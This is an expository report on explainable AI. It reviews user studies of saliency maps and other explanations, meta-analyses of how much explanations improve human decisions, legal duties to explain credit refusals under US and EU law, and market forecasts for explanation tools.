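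| Effect of the maps | Share of the 47 studies |
|---|---|
| A benefit | 55.3% |
| No effect | 70.2% |
| A cost | 29.8% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because one study can count in several rows, for example if the maps helped with some images and made no difference with others. They measure how often studies found each effect but not how large it was, and Müller advises against reading too much into them. The negative effects included slower work as well as more mistakes.

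The 68 studies vary in quality, and only 52.9% reported a statistical analysis of how people performed. About half of the publications presented a new technique and added a user study to it, so the researchers had an interest in a good result. Most participants were laypeople, and only 8.8% of the studies used experts in the field the images came from.

### Judging the model and judging the image

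Müller attributes much of the variation to what people had to judge. In about half of the studies, they had to judge the model, for instance by predicting its output or saying whether it relied on something it shouldn't. In most of the others, they had to judge the image, for instance by naming a bird or finding a disease. Maps helped fairly often with questions about the model and rarely with questions about the image.

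People benefited most consistently when they had to find a fault in the model. With maps, they were more likely to report that a classifier relied on a spurious feature, as the students in the wolf and husky experiment did. They were also better at predicting the mistakes this caused. Professional developers also told interviewers that they used maps to form and test suspicions about a model.

Müller's explanation is that a saliency map shows where a model found its evidence, which is often enough for a person to recognise a spurious feature. For example, if the map highlights the corner of an X-ray, anyone can see that the evidence lies outside the lungs.

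In three experiments by Colin and colleagues, people had to predict a classifier's output. Maps helped when the classifier had a bias and when it correctly distinguished two very similar kinds of leaf. They didn't help when it kept confusing two similar species of fox, presumably because the maps looked almost the same whether the classifier was right or wrong.

When the task was about the image, knowing which location a map highlighted usually didn't help people. Maps didn't help them recognise everyday objects, which they could already see, or estimate someone's age from a photograph. Müller suspects that people knew where to look but not how to estimate age from wrinkles. In a study by Sayres and colleagues, maps improved physicians' diagnoses when the disease was present but led them to find disease in normal images.

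When people were learning a difficult classification, seeing maps as feedback made them more accurate in a later test. In a study of experienced chess players, one kind of map helped them choose moves, but two others made their choices worse because those maps highlighted too few or too many positions.

The maps helped with tasks about the model mostly when the model was wrong, which is good for a developer looking for faults. They helped with tasks about the image only when the model was right, which is bad for a doctor, who most needs help when the model has made a mistake.

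Making the maps worse often had little effect on people's judgments. People estimated ages about as well with distorted maps as with normal ones, which suggests they weren't using the maps much. Well-placed maps can even do harm. In work by Maehigashi and colleagues, they led people to agree with the model's predictions whether the predictions were right or wrong.

### Faults that nobody suspects

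Adebayo and colleagues, who designed the sanity checks, also studied whether explanations help people decide if a model is good enough to sell. According to Müller, people who saw maps were less likely to recommend a model that relied on a spurious feature and more likely to recommend a sound one, though they didn't reject the faulty model completely. When the fault was mislabelled training data or weights that the researchers had reset, people tended to ignore the maps and judge by the predicted labels.

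In 2022 the team argued that post-hoc explanations may fail to reveal a spurious feature if the user doesn't already suspect it. This is a serious problem for the evidence on finding faults, because in nearly a quarter of the studies in Müller's review, the researchers had created the bias themselves by altering the model or the data. They usually know where the spurious feature is and can choose one that people will notice on a map. A developer doesn't know whether there is a fault, and the feature may be scanner grain that covers the whole film.

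DeGrave and colleagues used saliency maps to find a real fault, a model's reliance on side markers, but a side marker is easy to spot because it is a bright object in an otherwise empty corner. Developers can also stop looking too early. Balayn and colleagues watched AI experts find one apparent problem in a few examples and then not look for others. Müller still considers saliency maps valuable for detecting bias. The evidence supports this for faults that are visible and confined to one place, but it is much weaker for the faults developers are least likely to find without help.

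Adding information about what the model detected seems to help. In every study Müller found of maps combined with concept-based explanations, people did better than with maps alone. These explanations included similar images from the training data and scores for named concepts. The inventors of the combined method ran many of these studies, so independent tests would be more convincing.

### Choosing between predictions by their explanations

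People also find explanations other than saliency maps hard to use. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) compared two kinds of heat map with two kinds of prototype explanation in 19 experiments. Each experiment had 50 crowd workers, for a total of 950 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning.

The heat maps came from Grad-CAM and BagNet. The prototype explanations came from ProtoPNet and from ProtoTree, which reaches a decision by checking the image for a series of prototypes. All four explained classifications of 200 bird species. The team chose birds because few people can tell so many species apart, and hid the species names so that nobody could answer from memory.

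In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and said how confident they were that it was right. In the distinction task, they saw four predictions for the same photograph, each with its explanation, and had to pick the correct one, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. For ProtoTree, they instead made the last two decisions in the tree, which also led to one of four species.

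| Explanation | Right predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct choice among four, model right | Correct choice among four, model wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% | 26.4% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% | 32.0% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% | not tested |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% | not tested |

The team repeated the tests of Grad-CAM and BagNet with photographs of everyday objects. Across all the tests, people found about 60% of the explanations for wrong predictions convincing, and they picked the correct option about 40% of the time. Grad-CAM did best when the model was right, but when the model was wrong, people who used Grad-CAM maps to look for the correct answer did no better than chance.

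Kim and colleagues use the term "confirmation bias" for people's readiness to believe wrong predictions. They compared their results with chance, because participants without names or explanations would have had no basis for answering. Some of the 60% may therefore reflect a general tendency to believe a computer, whatever picture appears beside the prediction.

BagNet's results show that a faithful explanation can still be hard to use. BagNet always predicts the class whose map contains the most evidence, so a person can in principle read the prediction from the four maps. Yet when asked which class the model had predicted, people were right 50.4% of the time when the model was correct and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

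The prototype networks often didn't match people's judgments about which image patches were similar. ProtoTree's similarity scores had almost no correlation with people's ratings (0.06). Participants did understand how the tree worked, since they correctly answered 86.5% of the questions about a simple example.

At the end, the team asked how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be before people preferred it. The answer depended on what was at stake:

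| Use of the model | Extra accuracy people wanted |
|---|---|
| Recognising bird species | 6.2 points |
| Automatic grocery checkout | 8.2 points |
| Self-driving cars | 10.9 points |

People wanted the most extra accuracy where mistakes are most dangerous, so they valued explanations most there. They said this just after seeing how badly they had done with the explanations. Seeing their results lowered their ratings of their own understanding only slightly, from 3.8 to 3.5 out of 5. Nobody had to give up anything to get an explanation, so the figures reflect what people say they want, which may differ from what they would choose or pay for.

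Davoodi and colleagues criticised *HIVE*'s questions about prototypes. *HIVE* asked people to rate similarity on a fine scale, but people may disagree about what each point means. The interface also sorted the prototypes by species and hid the similarity values that ProtoPNet uses to reach its decision. It kept ProtoPNet's rectangles, which can make a prototype look more sensible than it is.

These are good reasons not to treat the results as conclusive about prototype networks. But the team had simplified the explanations because people in its pilot studies found the originals overwhelming. ProtoTree's full tree had 511 decision points. An explanation that keeps every value may represent the network better but be even harder to use. The criticism also doesn't affect the results for Grad-CAM and BagNet.

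### The average gain from an explanation

An operator usually sees the model's output with or without an explanation, so the question is what the explanation adds. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled 33 studies from 27 articles, covering images, text and tables. In each study, different groups of people made decisions that were either right or wrong.

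Studies measure performance in different ways, so Haag converted each result into a standardised difference:

g = (average score with explanations − average score without) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much people's scores differ. If it is 10 percentage points, g = 0.5 is a gain of 5 points.

| People with an explained model compared with | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
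| People with no model | 0.52 | 0.28 to 0.76 |
| People with the same kind of help but no explanation | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |

If scores had a standard deviation of 10 points, people with an explained model would score 5.2 points higher than people working alone, but only 0.9 points higher than people who saw the model's output without an explanation. Most of the benefit therefore comes from the output. A company that compared its explained product only with unaided staff could easily attribute that benefit to the explanations.

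Even this small gain may be an overestimate. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, which was higher if, for example, the researchers hadn't described how they assigned people to groups or had excluded participants afterwards. Explanations appeared to add 0.05 in studies at low risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.28 in those at high risk, though there were only four of these. Without those four, the average fell to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15, so it was no longer clearly above zero.

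This result concerns operators more than developers. Haag left out studies in which people had to predict the model's output, which is one way researchers measure whether people have noticed a bias. He also left out experiments that showed explanations only after the decision, as some training studies do. His average is therefore compatible with Müller's finding that maps help people find faults and learn categories.

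The type of explanation made no clear difference. The gain was 0.11 for feature attributions, 0.07 for examples and −0.02 for counterfactuals, but these differences could easily be due to chance.

In *Exploring the impact of explainable AI and cognitive capabilities on users' decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had 288 people decide on eight loan applications each. Counterfactual explanations made people more accurate, mainly by making them more willing to follow the model when it was right, while feature-based explanations didn't improve accuracy. Participants found the counterfactuals harder to understand, so a bank that chose its explanations by asking people which were clearest might have rejected the type that improved their decisions.

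### When people learn whether they were right

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone pooled 74 studies to test whether a person and a model together outperformed whichever of the two did better alone. On average the combination did worse, and explanations made no clear difference.

Explanations can pass Haag's test by making people who use a model more accurate, and still leave them less accurate than the model alone. Suppose a hospital's model is right 90% of the time, people working alone 70%, people with the model 80%, and people with the model and its explanations 82%. The explanations add two percentage points, but the hospital would do better using the model alone.

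Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human—AI synergy*, suspected that the experiments had given people no chance to learn when to trust the model. The typical study had a single session with no practice, a median of 30 decisions, and no feedback on whether each decision had been right. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave such feedback. Berger and colleagues divided the results accordingly. A positive g here means that the person and the model together beat the better of the two alone:

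| | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All studies | −0.17 (−0.37 to 0.00) | 0.12 (−0.28 to 0.34) |
| Studies with explanations | −0.31 (−0.48 to −0.11) | 0.30 (−0.18 to 0.48) |

When people had explanations but no feedback, people and the model together did clearly worse than the better of the two alone. When people had both explanations and feedback, the two together tended to do better than either alone, though the interval for the difference includes zero. In studies without explanations, there was no evidence that feedback made a difference.

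Feedback could make an explanation useful. A radiologist who learns the true diagnosis after each film may notice that flags are usually wrong when the map highlights the edge of the film. She could then reject such flags, even though nobody had told her what the map meant. Without feedback, she can only judge a flag by whether its explanation looks right, and the birds experiment showed that this helps little.

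But the evidence for this is thin. No study in the collection varied feedback while keeping everything else the same, so the ten studies that gave feedback may differ from the rest in other ways, such as having easier tasks. Only three of the ten tracked how people's use of the model changed over time, which is where learning would show.

One experiment that gave people feedback after every decision found no clear benefit from explanations. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues (2020) had 300 laypeople predict either whether a defendant would reoffend or whether someone had a high income. Each person did 10 practice cases and 50 test cases. A third worked alone, a third saw a model's prediction, and a third saw both the prediction and a rule naming the features that were enough to determine it.

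Seeing the prediction made people more accurate on the income cases, but adding the rule made no significant difference. Neither helped on the reoffending cases. Of the 200 people who had a model, 14 were more accurate than their model, and four of those 14 had seen explanations.

The models may have been too accurate for explanations to help these participants. The income model was right about 84% of the time and the reoffending model about 69%, compared with 64% for people who judged the reoffending cases without a model. Someone less accurate than the model will usually do best to follow it, whatever the explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and models did well together when the people alone were better than the model. Explanations should therefore be more likely to help experts, who have information the model lacks.

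### Factory workers and radiologists

The best evidence that explanations improve judgment comes from experts at work. Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*, ran two experiments with hypotheses registered in advance. In one, 48 workers at a Siemens factory each checked 200 pictures of circuit boards for defects. In the other, 113 radiologists in the United States each checked 50 chest X-rays for lung lesions, which are abnormal spots that may be cancer. Everyone saw a score from the model, and half also saw a heat map.

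The team measured performance mainly by balanced accuracy, which averages the share of defective items people recognised and the share of sound items they passed.

| | Factory, score only | Factory, score and map | Radiology, score only | Radiology, score and map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
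| Correct outputs followed | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

In the factory study, workers with maps followed the model more often when it was right and overruled it more often when it was wrong, without taking longer. Nearly three quarters of them did better than the model alone. The sample was small, but it included almost everyone on one shift, and laypeople who tried the same task gained almost as much from the maps.

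The task suited the maps well. A missing component is in one place, and the workers had a picture of a faultless board beside the one they were checking. When the map marked a spot, they could compare that spot in the two pictures and see whether the model was right. Müller cites a long line of research on visual inspection in which highlighting the right area helped people find what they were looking for. The maps in the factory probably also helped by pointing to possible defects. A model that drew a box around each suspected defect, without explaining how it had reached its score, might have helped just as much.

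The radiologists gained less, and only on films with no lesion, since they found the same share of lesions with and without maps. The figures imply that they correctly cleared about 68% of the lesion-free films without maps and 77% with them. Patients whose films are correctly cleared avoid a CT scan they don't need.

The maps may also have increased overreliance, because radiologists who saw them overruled fewer of the model's mistakes. The model was wrong on only five of the 50 films, so this difference could be due to chance. Whether such a change does harm depends on how often the model is right:

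share of correct decisions = p × (correct outputs followed) + (1 − p) × (wrong outputs overruled)

Here p is the share of the model's outputs that are right. The model was right on 45 of the 50 films, so p was 0.9, and the radiologists' share of correct decisions rose from about 71% to 79%. If the radiologists had responded to the maps in the same way but the model had been right less than about 42% of the time, the maps would have made their decisions worse. A model that is accurate on average can be that unreliable for some patients. For example, the invented classifier in the section on testing detected only 40% of collapsed lungs when there was no chest drain.

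In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, published in *JAMA* in 2023, some clinicians saw predictions from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. The biased models made the clinicians less accurate, and image-based explanations didn't reliably prevent this. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier experiment of this kind in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points. They suggest that the gain was smaller than in their own experiments because seeing biased models reduced participants' trust.

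That is possible, but it hardly counts in favour of explanations. Hospitals want them partly because a model may be biased without anyone knowing. The Siemens workers could check the model's claim about each board by looking at the board, but a clinician can't settle a diagnosis just by looking at the highlighted patch of lung.

### Why trust and automated scores are poor guides

Experiments that test people's judgment take effort, so researchers often evaluate explanations in easier ways. Some ask people how clear an explanation is or how much they trust it. Others compute a score, for example with a deletion test or by comparing a saliency map with the outline of the object in the image.

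Müller reports that saliency maps often increased trust without improving performance. An explanation that makes people accept more of the model's outputs tends to raise their trust, but it improves their decisions only if they accept more of the right outputs without accepting too many wrong ones. Trust ratings alone don't show whether decisions improved. In an experiment by Cau and colleagues, saliency maps made people agree more with the model when its confidence was low and less when its confidence was high, the opposite of what they should have done.

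Automated scores have a different weakness, which is that they don't measure whether an explanation helps the person using it. A deletion test measures only how well a map matches the model's behavior. A map can score perfectly by marking the lower lung and still not help a radiologist who was already looking there. How much it helps her depends on what she knows, what she has to decide and whether she can check the claim, and the score measures none of these.

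Scores for how well a map matches the object don't predict people's judgments any better. Kim and colleagues compared three such scores for Grad-CAM with their results, and found almost no correlation with people's confidence in a prediction and no meaningful relationship with their choices among the four options. When the team repeated the test on everyday objects and told people what each photograph showed, people did slightly worse. Kim and colleagues suggest that knowing the answer may have led people to prefer maps that covered the object, even when those maps were for wrong predictions.

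Researchers still rely on both kinds of measure. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool them and smoothed some of the networks' internal values. The resulting maps were cleaner and more stable than maps from the same training without smoothing, and 65 people rated them as more sufficient and more trustworthy. But on one of the three image collections, the smoothed network classified only 66.6% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 96.3% for a network with ordinary training. The training makes networks harder to fool, but people who judge a network by how trustworthy its maps look could easily prefer the one that makes more mistakes on unaltered pictures.

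Measuring performance directly needn't cost much. Kim and colleagues paid participants $12 an hour, and one of their 50-person tests of Grad-CAM cost $70. The time spent designing a good test costs more, and a hospital would also need radiologists, who charge considerably more than crowd workers.

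## Why deployment is expected to raise demand for explanations

On average, explanations add little to the decisions of the people who see them. A bank may need them anyway, because the law obliges it to tell refused applicants why. People who expect the spread of machine learning to increase demand for explanation tools usually reason from duties like this one:

1. Models make more and more decisions.
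2. More of those decisions affect people's money, health or liberty.
3. Someone has to answer for them.
4. Whoever answers has to give reasons.
5. Nobody can give a model's reasons without a tool.

Each step keeps only a share of what the step before it delivered, so the argument amounts to a multiplication:

decisions that need a tool = model decisions × share with serious effects × share someone must answer for × share answered with reasons × share of those reasons that need a tool

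If the number of model decisions doubles and the last share halves, the result stays the same. Forecasting demand from deployment alone means assuming that the four shares hold steady.

### From deployment to decisions about people

Adoption surveys are a poor measure of the decisions that people may want explained, because they usually ask firms whether they use AI, not what it decides. A firm that drafts emails with a chatbot counts as a user, although it is unlikely to have to justify the emails. The need for explanations grows much more when a bank replaces a simple credit formula with a neural network, but a survey may miss this change because the bank may have counted as a user for years.

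Models already decide quite small matters. In Austria, a mobile phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy enough. Her case reached the EU's highest court and led to the most important ruling so far on explanations.

EU legislators have listed the uses of AI they consider most dangerous for individuals. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026), these uses include employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and the courts. Leaseurope's *New application dates for high-risk AI system rules* (2026) adds that software for judging a person's creditworthiness also counts as high-risk. The list indicates where laws will apply, but not how many decisions models make in these fields.

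A model can seriously affect people without anyone having a duty to explain it. US courts use COMPAS although its owner keeps the model secret. In medicine, a doctor is usually responsible for the diagnosis, and regulators have mostly asked device makers for evidence that their devices work. Deployment is most likely to raise demand for explanations in credit, because lenders in many countries have to give reasons to the people they refuse.

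### What a US lender has to tell a refused applicant

US lenders have had to explain credit refusals since the 1970s, long before any of them used neural networks. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, the rule that implements it, a lender must give a refused applicant specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. The lender can't just say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

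The regulation's official commentary requires the reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored. This duty of faithfulness is narrow, because the commentary advises against giving more than about four reasons and doesn't require the lender to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, the lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short.

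Lenders commonly meet the duty with reason codes, which are numbered standard phrases. One code, for instance, means that card balances are too high compared with the credit limits. The lender still has to work out which codes apply. Under the commentary, a lender using a scoring system can choose the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below either the average for all applicants or the average for people who only just passed. The lender can also use other methods that produce substantially similar results.

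Suppose a bank's scorecard has three factors and a pass mark of 80, and an applicant scores 70:

| Factor | Her points | Average, all applicants | Gap | Average, people who just passed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debt | 20 | 32 | −12 | 35 | −15 |
| Income | 35 | 30 | +5 | 28 | +7 |
| Years in job | 15 | 28 | −13 | 18 | −3 |
| Total | 70 | 90 | −20 | 81 | −11 |

The applicant's main problem is her short time in the job, with debt close behind, when she is compared with all applicants, but it is clearly her debt when she is compared with people who just passed. Either list of reasons is lawful, and a clerk could produce it with a spreadsheet. The bank needs no explanation tool because the scorecard is interpretable by design.

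If the bank moves to a neural network, it has no points to compare, so the law does then create a need for something like SHAP. For a model that only adds up points, SHAP in its usual form returns exactly the gaps in the table, with the chosen comparison group as its baseline. It can also produce this kind of number for a network, but the factors in a network interact, and the commentary doesn't explain how to judge whether the results are "substantially similar" when there are no points to check them against.

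The bank also has to choose one method. Two methods can disagree about whether a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, as they did for one data scientist in the study by Krishna and colleagues. The bank must then decide whether to list the bankruptcy on a notice that is supposed to be accurate.

### Guidance that the consumer bureau withdrew

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, published a circular on credit decisions made with complex algorithms. Its central point, as reproduced by the law firm Krieg DeVault, is that a lender can't excuse a failure to comply by saying that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. This was the closest the agency came to requiring lenders to explain their models. In a later circular, the CFPB warned lenders not to tick the nearest box on its sample forms' checklist of common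 reasons if the real reason wasn't listed.

The CFPB announced the withdrawal of both circulars in *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Its own list, *Withdrawn Guidance*, gives 12 May 2025 as the date for the circular on complex algorithms. The circular on sample forms appears in Forvis Mazars' *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements* (2025).

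The withdrawal didn't change the Act, the regulation or its commentary, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. An article from the National Consumer Law Center, NCLC (2025), explains how consumer lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court. But lenders no longer have a clear sign that the federal regulator would look closely at reasons drawn from a complex model, and they will probably consider that when deciding how much to spend on better explanations.

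### What the EU court requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people rights over decisions that software makes about them without human involvement, if the effects are legal or similarly significant. They can contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The word "explanation" appears only in the preamble, which isn't binding, and legal scholars argued for years about whether the law contained a right to an explanation.

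The Court of Justice of the European Union held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation", because they can't effectively contest a decision if they don't understand the reasons for it. The company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data in a concise and intelligible form, even if its model is complex.

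The Court held that a company can't meet the duty by sending out a complex formula or a detailed description of every step, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. An expert appointed by the Vienna court had wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose the formula, the value it assigned to the woman for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted scores the company had calculated for other people over a year, so that the woman could check whether the information was accurate.

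The Court suggested that, for a credit profile, a national court could find a simpler explanation sufficient, one that tells the person how far different data would have led to a different result. This is very close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017. A bank can find one by running the model again with different data, such as a smaller debt. For a model with a few dozen inputs, the bank's own staff could write a short program to do this.

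The requirement to describe what the company "actually applied" is harder to meet. Dun & Bradstreet had told the woman that it gave certain data about her "equal weighting". According to the Vienna court, the information it sent her suggested that she was creditworthy, yet the phone company had refused her because of Dun & Bradstreet's assessment of her. The Court held that if the two results did differ, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain the difference. So a company can't satisfy the law by explaining a calculation other than the one that led to the refusal.

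The judgment doesn't settle whether an approximation would be good enough. This is a problem for tools such as LIME, which explain a simplified stand-in for the model, but not for counterfactuals.

A company can't refuse access outright by citing trade secrets. It has to give the information it considers secret to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that a country can't exclude the right of access as a rule whenever access would endanger a trade secret, as Austrian law did. The authority or court needs somebody who can interpret the model, so some of the demand for explanations may come from authorities and courts.

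Companies can't easily avoid the GDPR by leaving the final decision to someone else. Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects* summarises an earlier ruling, from 2023, on the German credit agency SCHUFA. The Court held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if another firm "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to sign or end a contract. The duty to explain can therefore fall on the company that calculates the score. A few such companies may serve thousands of lenders and shops. They also employ the people who built the models, and those people are better placed than most to write their own explanation software.

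The Austrian case also shows how slowly a legal right creates demand for explanations. A court had already ruled against Dun & Bradstreet in October 2019. When the woman tried to enforce that ruling, the City of Vienna refused because it found that the company had told her enough, although the company had told her nothing more since the ruling. The EU judgment came more than five years after that ruling, and it only sent the case back to Vienna with instructions. Few people will fight that long over a phone contract, and a company that knows this has less reason to buy good explanations.

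### Article 86 and the delay to the AI Act

A bank might avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions by having a loan officer make a real decision, with the model's score as one consideration among several. The EU's AI Act was written partly with such cases in mind. Under *Article 86*, a person can demand an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on output from a listed high-risk system and the decision seriously affects her. The organisation has to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

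Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, which may involve much less than explaining the model. A bank could write: "Our software recommended refusal, mainly because of your debts. An officer checked your payslips and agreed." The bank would need an explanation tool only to identify debts as the main reason, and only if its model were too complex to read. The article has formally applied since 2 August 2026, so courts have had little time to decide how much detail to require.

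It is unclear whether Article 86 applies yet. In July 2026 the European Union amended the AI Act through the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main duties for high-risk systems. Those duties now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, including many medical devices. The amendment's stated reasons are late technical standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. It postpones only three sections of the Act, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. Holistic AI's *Article 113*, which sets out the amended timetable, therefore leaves Article 86 under the general date of August 2026.

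If an applicant who was refused credit relied on that date, the bank could argue that no credit model counts as high-risk before December 2027, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk. She could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of uses, which includes credit scoring.

The bank's other objection seems stronger. The Act applies to systems in use before the new date, December 2027, only if their design changes significantly afterwards. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the cut-off for existing systems has moved along with the deadlines. On a literal reading, then, users of today's credit models owe nobody an Article 86 explanation now, and won't later unless they redesign the models. The applicant could answer that the amendment's preamble justifies this exemption as relief for the makers of systems, whereas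 Article 86 binds their users. But the exemption covers "operators", which in the Act includes users.

The delay therefore probably postpones Article 86 in practice, though the legislators never said so. Lenders also have a reason to introduce new models before December 2027. They will then have to decide whether retraining a model on fresh data counts as a significant change to its design, which the amendment doesn't specify.

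The GDPR right is unaffected, because the AI Act leaves data protection law as it is. For the applicant whose debt was too high, the three laws lead to quite different letters:

| Law | When it applies | What the bank might write | What it needs to write this |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Regulation B | Every refusal of credit | "Amount of debt; years in job" | A scorecard, or attributions for a complex model |
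| GDPR | Refusals that rest on an automated score | "We used your income, debt and time in your job. With a debt of €12,000, we would have approved the loan." | The ability to run the model again |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Refusals based partly on a high-risk system, if the GDPR gives no such right | "Our software recommended refusal because of your debt, and an officer agreed." | A record of how the bank decided, and sometimes attributions |

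Only the GDPR letter tells her what she could change. None of them would reveal that the bank's model relied on a spurious feature, which only developers and auditors can check.

### New duties elsewhere

Other laws also call for more explanation. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026 and covers "high-impact" AI, which includes loan screening. Providers need a plan for explaining a system's final result, the main criteria behind it and, in outline, the training data, but only as far as technically feasible. A provider with a very complex model could use that qualification to explain less. The government has also said it won't impose fines for at least a year.

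French law requires more, but only of public bodies. Since 2016 they have had to tell citizens, on request, how far an algorithm contributed to a decision about them, which data it processed, and which parameters and weights it applied to their case. An office that uses a points system can take this information directly from the system, but one that uses a neural network would struggle, because the network's weights mean nothing to the citizen and the attributions that explanation tools produce are not weights. The law therefore gives public bodies a good reason to choose models that are interpretable by design, which would reduce their need for separate explanation tools.

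The AI Omnibus also created a new source of demand for explanations: the EU's AI Office, which can now order certain companies to give it access to their AI systems and explain them. Its powers cover systems built on general-purpose models from the same corporate group, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. A company that refuses to comply with an investigation risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily turnover, a much bigger threat than one applicant's complaint. An engineer may still be able to satisfy the officials with good test results and documentation, without computing any attributions.

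### Reasons without explanation tools

The argument's last step, that demand for explanations creates demand for tools, is its weakest, because firms can often give reasons without a tool. US lenders sent out reason codes for decades using models simple enough to read. If readable models are as accurate as complex ones on credit data, as Rudin argues, a strict law could increase demand for explanations but reduce demand for tools, because lenders would keep their scorecards.

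Many legal duties require documents. The GDPR requires companies to tell people that they make automated decisions, and the AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. When national bodies that protect fundamental rights investigate, the amended Act entitles them to information and documentation created under it. A lawyer or developer writes most of this material once for each system, and needs to know how the system was built and how well it performs. This work will grow with deployment, but it will fall mostly to compliance departments.

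Logs and monitoring may serve the same buyers better. A log of a loan decision can record the applicant's data, the model's version and score, and whether an officer overruled it. If the applicant complains, the bank can check whether the model used the wrong figure for her debt, which an attribution might not reveal. If the bank has also kept the old model, it can rerun it with a different debt figure and write to tell her whether the result would have changed, as the EU court suggested. Monitoring shows whether the model is becoming less accurate or refusing one group more often than before. Neither logs nor monitoring can give the reason for an individual output, but a manager deciding whether to keep using the model may not need it.

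The AI Act requires both for high-risk systems. Its postponed sections require systems to keep automatic logs and to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output. The transparency requirement is probably the strongest reason in the Act to buy an explanation tool, and it won't apply to lenders until December 2027.

Some legal scholars doubt that people want explanations. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people who complain about an algorithm usually want someone to do something about it. They thought that auditors who compare a system's inputs and outputs could be more effective than individual explanations. Their argument resembles the case for testing models, and both approaches leave the individual applicant without a reason for the decision.

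Supporters of the deployment argument can fairly reply that some firms can't easily avoid needing explanation tools. A US lender that uses a neural network must state accurate principal reasons for every refusal, and can't get them by inspecting the model directly. If neural networks predict defaults better, more lenders will face this problem, whatever happens to the AI Act. Companies face a similar problem when their scores have too many inputs for a simple search to find a counterfactual that applicants could act on.

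Even these firms can use one tool to explain many decisions. A lender that uses one network to refuse 100,000 applicants a year has to give each of them reasons, but it can produce all the reasons with one program. If it doubles its lending, it will need more computing time but probably no new software. Demand for tools depends much more on how many hard-to-read models firms use for decisions they must justify, and how often they replace those models, than on how many decisions they make.

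## What the market figures show, and who pays for the research

Several market-research firms make their money by selling forecasts of how much companies will spend on explanation tools. The Business Research Company's *Explainable AI Global Market Report 2026* costs $4,490 for one user. Lucintel's *Explainable AI Market Report* (2026) costs $4,850, and 360iResearch's *Explainable AI Market by Component, Methods, Technology Type, Software Type, Deployment Mode* costs $3,939. The firms publish the headline figures for free to advertise the full reports. Reports on fast-growing markets are easier to sell, so the publishers have a reason to be optimistic.

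Fortune Business Insights' *Explainable AI Market Size, Share, and Industry Analysis*, BCC Research's *Global Explainable AI Market* (2026) and Technavio's *AI Explainability And Transparency Market Analysis, Size, and Forecast 2026-2030* (2026) offer similar figures. The forecasts cover different periods, so comparing them takes some arithmetic. If a market grows at the same rate g every year:

size in 2030 = size in 2025 × (1 + g)⁵

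For 360iResearch, this gives $8.83 billion × 1.1308⁵, or about $16.3 billion. In the table, ≈ marks figures calculated from the publisher's numbers.

| Publisher | 2025, $ billion | Yearly growth | 2030, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 360iResearch | 8.83 | 13.08% | ≈16.3 |
| Technavio | 8.89 | 16.6% | ≈19.2 |
| Fortune Business Insights | 9.39 | 18.21% | ≈21.7 |
| BCC Research | ≈9.2 | 19.6% | 22.6 |
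| Lucintel | ≈9.5 | 21.0% | 24.7 |
| The Business Research Company | 9.73 | 20.7% | 24.96 |

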